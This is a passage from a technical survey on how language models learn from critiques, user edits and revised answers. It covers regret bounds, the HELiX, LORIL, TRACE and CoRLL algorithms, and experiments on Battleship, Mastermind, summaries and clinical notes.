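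The proof turns any sequence that would surprise a reader of comments into one that would surprise an observer of scores:

1. Take the longest sequence of answers that can keep surprising a learner that reads comments.
2. At each point in the sequence, two hypotheses fit the earlier comments but disagree about the next score.
3. Since the comments are discriminative, two hypotheses that both fit the earlier comments must also nearly agree about the earlier scores.
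4. The next answer would therefore surprise a learner that had seen only the earlier scores, so the eluder dimension is at least as large as the transfer eluder dimension.

The theorem compares two measures of complexity, but learning speeds can still differ greatly when the constant C is large. Suppose a critic reveals the score of one answer in 100, chosen at random, and writes uninformative comments on the rest. This feedback is discriminative with C = 100, and its complexity measure, applied to the loss multiplied by C, is no larger than the measure for plain scores. But the learner will need about 100 times as many rounds, since it learns nothing from 99 comments in 100. Learning from comments is "no harder than reward" in the everyday sense only if they reveal the score about as reliably as a rating would.

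Many useful comments are not discriminative. Xu and colleagues classify both preferences between two answers and expert demonstrations as non-discriminative in general, because neither has to reveal how the learner's own answer scored. In the three-answer example, the learner could suffer steady losses because it saw a right answer but no verdict on its own. Critiques often leave out this information too. For example, an editor who comments only on a report's style doesn't reveal how its factual errors affected the score.

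### HELiX

Xu and colleagues also provide an algorithm, HELiX, short for Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration. Each round has four steps:

1. Discard every hypothesis whose average loss on past feedback exceeds the lowest average loss by more than a set tolerance.
2. Look for an answer that is best under all the remaining hypotheses, and give it if there is one.
3. Otherwise, find the remaining hypothesis that promises the highest score, and give the answer that is best under that hypothesis.
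4. Read the feedback and start again.

In the 1,000-answer table, suppose the learner tries candidates 4, 2 and 1, and reads that the first wrong step is step 2. This leaves 90 of the 1,000 hypotheses, those with candidate 4 at step 1 and anything except candidate 2 at step 2. If the comment adds that step 2 should be candidate 7, only ten remain. Each has a different right answer, so there is no consensus yet. The best score under each hypothesis is 1, so the learner tries any one of the ten answers.

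The optimism in the third step keeps the loss from exploration small. If the answer scores as well as the hypothesis predicted, the learner has lost nothing in that round. If it scores worse, the hypothesis was wrong about that answer, and informative feedback will provide evidence against it. The transfer eluder dimension limits how often this second case can happen.

Over T rounds, the regret of HELiX is at most of order

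T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √dim_TE,

up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of hypotheses that the verifier can meaningfully distinguish and dim_TE is the transfer eluder dimension. The exponent is worse than the usual √T because the theorem assumes so little about the verifier. To be sure of keeping the true hypothesis despite noisy feedback, the learner has to tolerate an excess in total loss that itself grows like √T, and many false hypotheses survive along with the true one. If the learner can decode a score from each comment and the verifier uses squared error on that score, the tolerance can stay almost constant and the bound improves to √T.

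These bounds are loose for simple problems. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the general bound for the five-step problem with a measure of 50 guarantees an average loss of 0.1 a round only after about 25 million rounds. The √T rate would reduce this to about 5,000. Direct counting shows that a learner with noise-free feedback makes at most 45 mistakes, so its average loss falls to 0.1 within 450 rounds. The theorem is more useful for showing that regret per round goes to zero, and does so faster with better feedback, than for estimating how many critiques a learner needs.

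A language model can't search all possible hypotheses, so the version that Xu and colleagues tested approximates the algorithm with prompts. The program first prompts the model to write several hypotheses that fit the feedback so far, with an action for each. It then prompts a model to score every action under every hypothesis. If one action scores highest under all the hypotheses, the program plays it. Otherwise, it plays the action with the highest single score. The program has no separate verifier and relies on the model to propose only hypotheses that fit the feedback.

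In the tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played two games. In Battleship, it had 20 turns to find and sink three hidden ships, and after each shot it read whether it had hit a ship and saw a map of its earlier shots. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover the safe squares on a grid. The baseline wrote one hypothesis and one action per turn. HELiX collected more of the hidden reward than the baseline in both games, and also did better than a version without the consensus rule. In ten Battleship games that the researchers checked by hand, the model's list of hypotheses included the true one in about 96% of turns.

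HELiX used about four times as many tokens as the baseline in Battleship and 3.7 times as many in Minesweeper, so part of the gain may come from extra computation. Both methods also read the same feedback, so the games test a way of using feedback. They can't show that a model learns faster from comments than from scores, a claim that rests on the worked examples.

### Easy problems with an infinite measure

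A small transfer eluder dimension guarantees that HELiX will learn, but HELiX can also learn quickly when the dimension is infinite. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the feedback names a best answer and the other scores can be anything. For instance, the critic might write "number 417 is the best" whatever the learner tries. Two hypotheses can agree that number 417 is best and still disagree about the score of number 5, and no comment will resolve that disagreement. Number 5 can therefore keep surprising the learner however often it appears in the sequence, which makes the dimension infinite. But after a single comment, every surviving hypothesis agrees that number 417 is best, so HELiX gives that answer under its consensus rule.

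The measure captures how hard it is to learn all the scores, while the learner only needs to identify the best answer. This makes no difference in the reasoning example, where only one answer is right, but it matters for prompts with many answers of varying quality. Xu and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a measure that also gives a lower bound on regret.

The ordinary eluder dimension has a similar weakness. According to the lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), it is exponential even for a single ReLU neuron, one of the simplest components of a neural network, yet a different algorithm can learn that class much faster than the dimension suggests. A theorem that comments reduce the eluder dimension from enormous to small may therefore overstate their advantage, because learning from scores may be faster than the larger number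 suggests. This concern does not apply to the reasoning example, where the direct count shows that any search method given only a pass or fail can fail as many as 99,999 times in the worst case.

### A teacher who describes what the learner did

Learning from some comments is about as slow as learning from ratings, even when the comments are long. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) studies a teacher who responds to an answer by writing the instruction it would have fitted, without judging or correcting the answer. If someone tells a household robot to go to the kitchen and it goes to the bathroom, the teacher writes "go to the bathroom". Such descriptions are easy to collect because almost anyone can describe where a robot went, while demonstrating the right movements may take special equipment.

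In each round, the learner receives an instruction x, gives a response y, and reads the teacher's description x′. The teacher draws x′ from a distribution P(x′ | y), since people can describe the same response in different ways. The hidden score is P(x | y), the probability that the teacher would describe the response with the original instruction. The full model also includes a context, such as the layout of the house.

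Misra and colleagues prove that any algorithm's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses, K. Their hard case has two instructions, A and B, which arrive equally often. The teacher describes all but one of the K responses as A half the time and as B half the time. For the exceptional response, the probability of A is higher by √(K/T) and that of B is lower by the same amount. The exceptional response is the best response to A, and any other response is best for B. Each wrong choice adds √(K/T) to the regret.

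With 1,000 responses and a million rounds, √(K/T) is about 0.032, so the teacher describes the exceptional response as A about 53% of the time instead of 50%. Telling 53% from 50% takes on the order of 1,000 descriptions of the same response. Doing this for all 1,000 responses would use all million rounds. If the learner could read a description of every response in each round, it would find the exceptional one within several thousand rounds.

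To make this precise, the proof compares the hard case with a world that has no exceptional response. In that world, any learner gives at least half of the responses no more than 2T/K times each on average. If one of these responses is exceptional, the learner sees too few descriptions of it to notice reliably. So for at least one choice of the exceptional response, there is a probability of at least 1/(4e), or about 9%, that the learner chooses wrongly in at least an eighth of the rounds. In that case its regret is at least √(KT)/8, which is nearly 4,000 for these numbers. Regret also grows with √(KT) in the standard worst case for bandit feedback.

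A description of a response is evidence about which instructions that response would suit, but it need not give any information about other responses. In a table with instructions as rows and responses as columns, a description gives information about one column, but the learner needs to find the best cell in a row. In the hard case, the learner can still be wrong about nearly every response after reading any number of descriptions of the others. A comment that locates the first mistake in a chain of reasoning may be no longer than a description such as "go to the bathroom", but it determines the scores of thousands of answers.

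### Known features of the responses

Descriptions become much more useful if the learner knows how responses resemble one another. Misra and colleagues assume that d numbers summarize each response, and that the probability of a description depends on them linearly:

P(x | y) = f(x)ᵀ g(y).

The vector g(y) contains the features of the response, and f(x) measures how much each feature contributes to the probability that the teacher writes description x. The learner knows g but has to learn f. The table of probabilities then has rank at most d, however many responses there are. A description of one response now carries information about all responses with similar features.

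Their algorithm, LORIL, works as follows:

1. Fit f to all past descriptions by maximum likelihood.
2. For each possible response, estimate the probability that the teacher would describe it with the current instruction.
3. Add a bonus that is larger for responses whose features differ from those already tried.
4. Give the response with the highest total and record the teacher's description.

The bonus is proportional to √(g(y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ g(y)), where the matrix Σ summarizes the features of past responses. The resulting regret grows like √(dT), times logarithmic factors and a term for the size of the class that contains f, and does not depend on the number of responses K. With d = 10 features and K = 1,000 responses, √(dT) is a tenth of √(KT).

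Low rank alone doesn't produce this saving. The hard case has only two instructions, so its table has two rows and its rank cannot exceed 2. It is hard because the learner can't tell the exceptional response from the others without trying it. If the learner knew g, it could identify the exceptional response at once, because the other 999 would all have the same features. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the problem becomes substantially harder when g is unknown. For a language model, pretraining may supply useful features, but the theorem assumes that they are exactly right.

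In a simulation that met all the assumptions, LORIL had 12.3% less regret than the next best method. In a second test, the learner had to pick the image that matched an instruction, and the low-rank assumption did not hold. The researchers trained an image encoder to supply the features, and LORIL had 4.8% less regret than the next best method. The main competitors learned from the same descriptions but used less sophisticated exploration strategies, so these modest gains reflect LORIL's exploration strategy.

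### Rejecting a guess or naming what is missing

A comment's content can also make a large difference when the task and the learner stay the same. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, Li, Jiang and Li (2026) consider a user with K hidden requirements out of H possible ones, such as a film's genre and decade. Their algorithm, TRACE, keeps a list of accepted requirements. It proposes one more, produces several answers that meet the whole list, and accepts the proposal only if no comment contradicts the list.

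If comments can only contradict a guess, TRACE has to choose its proposals blindly. It is then guaranteed to find all K requirements with probability 1 − δ after about H · log(2K/δ) proposals, where H is the number of possible requirements. If comments also name a requirement that the learner has missed, with probability at least p each time they contradict a guess, the guarantee holds after about (64/p) · (K + log(4/δ)) proposals, whatever the value of H. For three requirements, 95% confidence and p = 1, that is 473 proposals. Blind search takes 4,788 if there are 1,000 possible requirements, but only 288 if there are 60. With these values, naming missed requirements reduces the guaranteed number of proposals only when there are about 100 or more possible requirements.

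The stronger guarantee also has strict conditions. A comment must never name a false requirement, and every false candidate must be incompatible with the true requirements. The decade of a film meets the second condition, since a film from the 1980s can't also be from the 1990s, but a happy ending doesn't, because a user who asked only for a comedy might well accept one.

Li and colleagues tested the difference on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with three positions. They raised the number of colours from three to 20, which raised the number of candidate requirements from nine to 60. With feedback that could only contradict a guess, the average number of proposals tested rose from 9 to 51, and the success rate fell from 100% to 74%. With feedback that named a missed requirement, the average rose from 4 to 18, and the success rate stayed at 99% or above. Naming the requirement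 clearly helped, but the number of proposals still rose more than fourfold while K stayed at three, so the test does not confirm that the number of proposals needed is independent of H.

In the same study, the small open model Qwen3-4B played twenty questions with three versions of the feedback: the game's raw text, a bare signal of whether that text contradicted the model's current guess, or the name of the attribute it had got wrong. The table gives success rates for three ways of prompting the model. Reflexion has the model write notes on its failures, and Self-Refine has it criticize and revise its own answers.

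| Prompting method | Raw text | Contradiction signal only | Attribute named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 12% | 43% | 100% |
| Reflexion | 11% | 29% | 100% |
| Self-Refine | 73% | 19% | 100% |

With direct prompting and Reflexion, the model did worse with full sentences than with a bare signal extracted from them, even though the sentences contained at least as much information. The model often failed to extract what it needed from the sentences. The theorems leave out this difficulty because they give the learner a verifier that can already interpret them.

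## Theory and simulation of edits that only partly improve an answer

An edit needs less interpretation than a comment because the user has already made the change. But people usually stop editing a model's answer once it is good enough for them. The edited answer is better than the original but may not be right, so the theorems about corrected answers don't cover it.

### Better but not best

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) introduced the standard model of this kind of feedback. In each round t, the learner sees a prompt x_t and gives an answer y_t, and the user returns another answer ȳ_t with a higher utility U. The learner never sees the value of U. For example, if a film service recommends one film and the customer rents another, the customer evidently preferred the second but might have liked a third even more.

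Coactive learning falls between bandit feedback and full information because the learner finds out about two answers per round. Ordinary preference training also compares two answers, but the learner must produce both, rather than getting the better one from the user.

The theory measures the quality of an edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieves. Feedback is strictly α-informative, for some α between 0 and 1, if

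U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ≥ α · [U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)],

where y*_t is the best answer. If the draft scores 0.4 and the best answer 0.9, the edit must score at least 0.65 when α is 0.5, but only 0.45 when α is 0.1. A corrected answer that is also the best one has α = 1.

Users sometimes fall short of this standard or make the draft worse. The theory allows for this by subtracting a slack term ξ_t from the right-hand side. If α is 0.5 and the user lowers the score in the example from 0.4 to 0.35, the slack is 0.30.

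Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether ordinary behaviour produces usable feedback, using data from 16 students who had searched Google for answers to ten questions. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list. The new list scored higher than the original on human ratings of relevance for about 60% of queries and lower for about 10%. Most of the remaining lists had not changed. The clicks stayed reliable even for students who had unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order.

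### The preference perceptron

The simplest algorithm assumes that utility is linear, so that U(x, y) = w*ᵀφ(x, y). The vector φ(x, y) lists features of the answer that the learner can compute, such as its length or whether it opens with a greeting. The vector w* contains the user's weights for these features, which the learner doesn't know. The learner starts with all its own weights w at zero and repeats two steps:

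1. Give the answer that scores highest under the current weights.
2. Read the edit and set w_{t+1} = w_t + φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t).

If the user shortens the draft and changes nothing else, the weight on length falls. The algorithm doesn't need α as an input. *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011) had already presented the algorithm and its regret bound.

After T rounds, the average regret per round is at most

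2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) · Σ ξ_t,

where R is the greatest possible length of a feature vector. The proof takes four steps. Write Δ_t for the difference φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t).

1. The learner's weights grow slowly. After an update, their squared length is ‖w_t‖² + 2w_tᵀΔ_t + ‖Δ_t‖². The middle term is never positive, because the learner chose the draft for having the highest score under w_t. The last term is at most 4R². So after T rounds the length of the weight vector is at most 2R√T.
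2. The same weights record every improvement. Multiplying them by w* gives Σ w*ᵀΔ_t, which is the total utility that the edits added.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The edits therefore added at most 2R‖w*‖√T in total.
4. Since the feedback is α-informative, the edits added at least α times the total regret, minus the total slack. Rearranging and dividing by αT gives the bound.

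The total improvement from edits can thus grow no faster than √T, so the average improvement per edit must shrink as T grows. Since each edit closes at least a share α of the gap to the best answer, the average gap must shrink too.

Suppose R and ‖w*‖ are both 1 and there is no slack. After 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.04 if α is 0.5 and 0.2 if α is 0.1. Edits that improve the answer a fifth as much make the bound five times as large, and the learner needs 25 times as many rounds, or 250,000, to bring it back to 0.04.

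The number of possible answers does not appear in the bound. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, attribute this to the user, who guides the exploration that the learner would otherwise do alone. In the 1,000-answer table, suppose the score is the share of the three steps that are right, and each edit fixes one wrong step. With one feature for each candidate at each step, the perceptron gives at most three wrong answers, because each edit raises the weight of the right candidate above the weights of the other nine at that step, and the learner keeps choosing that candidate from then on.

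No algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general, even if every edit is the best possible answer. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove this with a sequence of prompts that each depend on a feature the learner has never seen before, so nothing it learned earlier helps. Its average regret is 2/√T, which equals the upper bound for α = 1.

Regret may depend less on α for typical users than the bound suggests. In a simulation on web-search data, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 increased regret by much less than a factor of ten, because many edits improved the ranking by more than the minimum. In a second simulation, with film recommendations, the simulated user always returned the worst film that still met the standard, and regret fell much faster for high α than for low α.

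Slack has a more lasting effect, since its contribution to the bound need not shrink over time. It is also divided by α, so an average slack of 0.01 adds 0.02 to the bound if α is 0.5, and 0.1 if α is 0.1.

It also matters whether users fall short at random or systematically. Suppose a user closes half the gap in nine drafts out of ten and leaves the tenth unchanged. If the user skips drafts at random, the average edit closes 45% of the gap, and an average-case version of the theorem applies with α = 0.45 and no slack. If the user skips every prompt of a particular kind, the slack remains on those prompts, and the learner may never improve on them.

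### When utility is not linear

Linear utility requires that the learner's features include everything the user cares about, that their contributions add up, and that their weights are the same for every prompt. In the 1,000-answer table, the contributions don't add up if only the completely right answer scores 1. Fixing one of three wrong steps then adds nothing to the score, so an edit counts as an improvement only if it produces the completely right answer.

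Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2016), in *Coactive Critiquing*, analyze learners with missing features. They split each improvement into a part that the learner's features explain and a remainder η_t, and show that the remainders add (1/(αT)) · Σ η_t to the regret bound. If the learner has features only for tone and the user corrects facts, η_t is the whole improvement and the bound need not shrink as T grows.

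A critique can supply a feature the program lacks. In one example, a traveller changes a suggested trip to New York by replacing Central Park with the Museum of Modern Art, and explains that she prefers indoor activities in winter. The program adds "indoor activity in winter" to its features. It asks for such explanations only when no set of weights could rank every past edit above the draft it changed. But if the user makes random mistakes, this may happen even when no feature is missing, and the program could then ask for an explanation in every round.

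Tucker and colleagues drop the linear assumption. They consider any learner that predicts which of two answers is better, and weight each wrong prediction by the difference in utility between the answers. If L_T is the total loss over T rounds, average regret is at most (L_T + Σ ξ_t)/(αT). The learner always gives the answer it ranks highest, so every edit that improves the answer exposes an error in its ranking. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will keep L_T small, and nobody can calculate L_T in advance for a neural network.

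The CoRLL algorithm treats each draft and its edited version as a preference pair and trains on the pairs with DPO. In tests on film reviews, summaries and assistant replies, using models with 124 million to 13 billion parameters, it learned faster than conventional training, in which the model writes both answers in each pair. The advantage held when the edits were weak and noisy improvements.

Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, extend the α-informative condition to any correction that can be turned into a loss, such as telling a robot car to avoid doors. Regret again grows in proportion to 1/α. For coactive learning, however, their general theorem gives a bound that grows with T and guarantees nothing, so they return to the linear proof to recover the √T rate.

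### Three signals in one edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies what developers can do with a log of past edits. Each entry holds a prompt x, the starting model's draft y, and the version y′ that the user kept. Developers can train a model to imitate y′, use y′ and y as a preference pair for DPO, or use reinforcement learning to try to reduce the amount of editing.

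The aim is a policy whose answers need little editing. Let c(x, y) be the average amount of editing that users do to answer y, and π_ref the starting model. The target policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(−c(x, y)/β),

which stays close to the starting model but favours answers that users leave alone. As in DPO, β sets how close it stays.

The analysis of imitation and preference learning rests on an assumption about users, the balance equation. If q(y′|x, y) is the probability that a user turns draft y into y′, then

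q(y′|x, y) / q(y|x, y′) = π*(y′|x) / π*(y|x).

If the target policy gives a formal email three times the probability of a casual one, users must be three times as likely to edit the casual email into the formal one as to do the reverse. Among logged pairs of the same two answers, the probability that y′ is the edited version is therefore σ((c(x, y) − c(x, y′))/β), which is the relationship between preferences and scores that DPO assumes.

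The balance equation rules out a perfectly reliable editor. If users sometimes turn a bad answer into a good one but never the reverse, the ratio on the left is infinite. The target policy could match it only by giving the bad answer zero probability, but it gives nonzero probability to every answer the starting model can write.

Misra and colleagues also assume that users turn any draft into the single best answer with probability at least γ. Together, the two assumptions imply that editing brings a policy closer to the target. If q∘π is the distribution of texts that results when users edit drafts from policy π, then

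‖q∘π − π*‖ ≤ (1 − γ) · ‖π − π*‖.

The distance is total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The proof of this contraction lemma first sums the balance equation over all drafts, which shows that editing answers drawn from the target policy π* leaves their distribution unchanged. It then compares edited drafts from π with those from π*. Users write the best answer with probability at least γ in both cases, so any difference between the two sets of drafts can persist only in the remaining 1 − γ of probability.

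If a user keeps the draft unchanged four times in five and otherwise replaces it with an answer drawn from the target policy, the balance equation holds and the edited texts are exactly a fifth closer to the target than the drafts. For a starting model at a distance of 0.5, the edited texts are at 0.4. The lemma guarantees a much smaller improvement, because γ is the probability of one exact text, which would be tiny for a long email.

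### What each signal costs

| Signal | Error that may remain with unlimited data | What increases the number of edits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text | Up to a multiple of (1 − γ) times the starting model's distance from the target | A larger set of candidate policies |
| Preference pair | None | Logged pairs that are unlike the trained model's answers |
| Edit cost | None | Drafts that rarely resemble good answers, and a complex cost model |

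Imitation leaves an error because it trains the model to reproduce users' edited texts, whose distribution differs from the target. More data only brings the model closer to that distribution. For the user who rewrites one draft in five, a model trained on a million edits is still at a distance of about 0.4 from the target.

Preference learning avoids this error because a pair shows the direction of improvement, even when the step is small. Its difficulty is coverage, since the log contains only the starting model's drafts and edits of those drafts, and the trained model may write quite different texts. The bound includes a constant C, which compares the error on pairs that involve the trained model's answers with the error on logged pairs. In the full version of the theorem, the number of edits needed grows with C² and grows exponentially with how far the candidate policies can depart from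 the starting model.

The proof treats each edited text in the logged pairs as a fresh answer from the target policy, which is true only for users who ignore the draft. For the user who keeps 80% of drafts unchanged, those logged pairs contain the same text twice and provide no information. C should then be five times as large, and the number of edits in the guarantee 25 times as large. Cautious editing slows preference learning but leaves no permanent error.

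Cost learning, which doesn't need the balance equation, fits a model that predicts how much users will edit an answer. It then trains the policy to minimize the highest cost consistent with the data, so that the policy can't exploit answers about which little is known. The number of edits needed depends on the eluder dimension of the cost model and on how often the starting model writes good answers. If the starting model gives an answer 1% of the time and the target policy nearly always gives it, the bound grows by a factor of about 100.

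### A simulation with strong and weak editors

Misra and colleagues tested imitation, preference learning and two ways of combining them on two tasks, summarizing articles and writing emails. They left out cost learning because the version they had analyzed is too hard to compute. The articles came from four sources, and each source had its own hidden list of preferences, such as bullet points, brevity or a question-and-answer style. The model had to infer from the article which preferences applied.

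Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and the larger Qwen3-32B simulated the users, editing the drafts to fit hidden preferences listed in its prompt. A strong user edited for every preference, while a weak user edited for only a few each time. The logs held 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails for each type of user. Each trained model was then tested over 200 rounds with the strong user.

The table shows the average edit cost in those rounds, which is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced divided by the length of the answer. Lower is better, and the figure can exceed 1 when an edit adds many words. The columns are labeled by whose edits the models trained on.

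| Method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation (SFT) | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The early ensemble trains one model on the sum of the DPO and imitation objectives. The late ensemble keeps the three trained models separate and uses a bandit algorithm to choose among them during the test, based on the edit costs so far.

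The theory predicts that imitation works better when users edit more thoroughly, and the results on summaries support this. Imitating strong users cut the cost from 0.95 to 0.54, while imitating weak users barely reduced it. On emails, the difference was only 0.03, which is within the variation between runs.

The theory also predicts that preference learning does better than imitation when users are weak. It did so in both tasks, although on summaries imitation's results varied so much between runs that the 0.10 gap is not reliable. When Misra and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.3 70B as the user, the gap on summaries disappeared, with 0.77 for imitation and 0.78 for preference learning. On emails, preference learning still did better, at 0.30 against 0.39.

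Other results fall outside the theory. On summaries, preference learning did worse with strong users' edits than with weak users', and worse than no training. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off repetitive text before measuring costs. No theorem covers the early ensemble, which had by far the lowest cost on summaries, possibly because the imitation term keeps the model writing normal text while the preference term pushes it past the edits. But the early ensemble was no better than the starting model when trained on weak users' emails. The late ensemble had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method, at 0.159 compared with 0.161 for the next smallest.

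Since language models supplied both the training edits and the test scores, the simulation shows only that a model can learn a hidden list of preferences from another model's rewrites. Human users may change their minds, miss errors or stop editing when they run out of time. The score also doesn't measure quality, because it doesn't penalize a serious mistake that the user overlooks and penalizes a harmless rewording as much as a correction to a drug dose.

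### What edits leave unchanged

Edited texts stay close to their drafts because users rarely consider every possible answer. *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) models a user as someone who searches a limited set of alternatives and returns the best one. When that set contains only small changes to the draft, most of the draft's flaws remain in the edited version.

How much this bias matters depends on the training method. Suppose drafts often contain a clumsy opening and a wrong date, and users fix the opening but never check the date. Imitation raises the probability of everything in the edited text, including the wrong date. The preference perceptron updates only on the difference between the draft and the edited text, so the date's weight stays the same. In DPO, text before the first change cancels exactly because it is identical in both answers. Later text, including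 the date, cancels only approximately because it follows different words in each answer. Methods based on pairs therefore mostly avoid reinforcing the flaw, but they don't remove it.

Repeating the process reduces the bias of imitation. Misra and colleagues analyze a learner that trains on edited texts, writes new drafts, collects new edits and trains again. For the user who rewrites one draft in five, each round leaves 80% of the previous distance to the target, so ten rounds leave about 11% of the original distance, apart from errors due to limited data. Keeping those errors small enough takes more edits each round, and the tenth round needs more than 50 times as many as the first. Users must also keep editing drafts that are already nearly good enough. Further rounds don't help if nobody corrects the date.

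Users may also add information that the model had no way of knowing. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analyzed 30,000 medical encounters in which clinicians had used an AI product to draft their notes. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs didn't support, such as a recent laboratory result. Such an edit improves that patient's note, but a model trained to imitate it learns to add plausible results for patients who have none.

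To measure the effect with data they could share, Jeong and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to edit drafts of hospital summaries towards versions that clinicians had written. They then fine-tuned three small open models on the edited drafts. All three covered more of the medical terms in the clinicians' summaries, but also made up more information. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 2.32 to 2.14 for Gemma 3 4B.

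Undoing the unsupported edits before training largely prevented this decline and preserved much of the gain in coverage. GPT-5.5 also picked out the edits to undo, and for Gemma's drafts it agreed with clinicians in 78% of the 150 cases checked. Nurse practitioners then compared summaries for ten hospital admissions. In eight cases, they found the original model's summary better supported by the patient's records than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original in nine cases.

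## Experiments that train a model on its own revised answers

A person can write a critique of a model's answer and have the model revise it, rather than editing the answer themselves. Developers then train the model on the revised answer without showing it the critique, so that it learns to answer well on the first attempt.

### Imitation learning from language feedback

Jérémy Scheurer, Angelica Chen, Ethan Perez and co-authors developed an early version of this idea between 2022 and 2024 and called it imitation learning from language feedback, or ILF. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, give its general form:

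1. The model answers a prompt.
2. A person writes a critique of the answer.
3. A model reads the prompt, the answer and the critique, and writes several revised answers.
4. An automatic test or a scoring model selects the best one.
5. Developers fine-tune the original model on the prompt and the selected answer.

The selection step can be read as Bayesian inference, which updates a prior belief in the light of evidence. If q(y) is the probability that the revising model writes answer y, the answers that pass a test have the distribution

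q(y | pass) = q(y) · P(pass | y) / P(pass).

The revising model has a prior over possible answers, and the test provides evidence about whether the one it proposes is right. A good critique improves the prior. In the 1,000-answer table, a critique that corrects a first mistake at step 2 leaves only ten possible answers, so a guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right instead of 1 in 1,000. The model trains on the same right answer with or without the critique, but with it needs a hundredth as many attempts on average to find that answer.

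Chen and colleagues derive the method from a target distribution that gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(βR(y)), where R is the score and β sets how strongly the target favours high scores. They can't sample from this target directly, so they sample revised answers and weight each one by its target probability divided by q(y), the probability of sampling it. They can't compute q(y) either, so they assume it is about the same for every revised answer. When β is large, only the best revised answer keeps any weight, and the method reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on that answer. The method uses the critique only to make a good answer easier to find, and doesn't use anything else the critique reveals about the table.

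Chen and colleagues' code experiment used CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters. The model attempted 974 short Python problems 30 times each and never solved 321 of them. Annotators wrote critiques and corrected programs for some of its failures. The researchers used 44 of these cases to train a second copy of the model to revise programs. That copy was then given critiques for 128 other problems and wrote at least one working program for 61% of them, which gave 78 programs for the final fine-tuning. The table gives results on 100 test problems.

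| Fine-tuning data | Right in one try | Right at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference programs from the dataset | 22% | 63% |
| Programs corrected by people | 33% | 68% |
| Programs revised after human critiques (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| Programs revised after critiques by InstructGPT | 25% | 59% |

With 100 test problems, the difference between 33% and 36% could easily be due to chance. The content of the critiques did affect the revisions. Before any fine-tuning, the model repaired 13.8% of programs within ten tries when given each program's own critique, and 4.0% when given a critique of a different program.

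Annotators criticized up to 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts. After fine-tuning on 5,000 revised summaries, GPT-3's summaries beat human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on 5,000 human-written summaries gave 28.9%, and fine-tuning on model-written summaries that nobody had criticized gave 27.3%. Each figure is plus or minus 1.7 points, so the evidence that the critiques helped is weak. Using a reward model trained on preference pairs to pick the best of 64 samples worked better than any of the fine-tuned models. Combining this method with ILF brought the win rate to 50.8%.

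These results are now mainly of historical interest, since current models routinely solve programming problems like these. Later work used revised answers in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps producing new answers as it improves.

### Why practice at revising barely helps the first answer

Song and colleagues study RL from Text Feedback. The model produces a first answer y₀ to the prompt x₀ and receives a critique. It then produces a second answer y₁ to a longer prompt x₁, which contains the original prompt, the first answer and the critique. Once the model is deployed, users will see only first answers, because nobody will be there to write critiques.

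Ordinary multi-turn training maximizes the total reward of both answers. When the second answer succeeds, the update raises π(y₁ | x₁), the probability of giving that answer after the critique, but does not directly raise π(y₁ | x₀), the probability of giving it on the first try. The first answer also gets some credit for a later success, but this reinforces the failed attempt that came before it.

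Song and colleagues tested multi-turn training with GRPO on Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying. It brought second answers to 64% correct, from 12% for the untrained model, but first answers reached only 35%, compared with 37% when the model trained on single answers. Binary Matrix, which asks for the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, was the only one of three puzzles where practice at revising carried over to first answers. Multi-turn training brought them to 95% correct, compared with 12.5% for single-answer training.

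### Turning second answers into first answers

Song and colleagues' first method, self-distillation, uses second answers to train the model's response to the original prompt. The derivation starts from the expected score of a first attempt and multiplies and divides by π(y | x₁):

Σ π(y | x₀) R(y) = Σ π(y | x₁) · [π(y | x₀) / π(y | x₁)] · R(y), where both sums run over all answers y.

The right-hand side is an average over second answers, with each score multiplied by the ratio in brackets, called the importance weight w. Its gradient is

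E[ w · (R(y₁) − b) · ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀) ], with y₁ drawn from π(· | x₁).

The number b is the baseline. GRPO normally sets b to the average score of the second answers in the group, but the update is then zero whenever all N of them get the same score. As with single answers, this happens with probability p^N + (1 − p)^N, where p is now the success rate of second answers.

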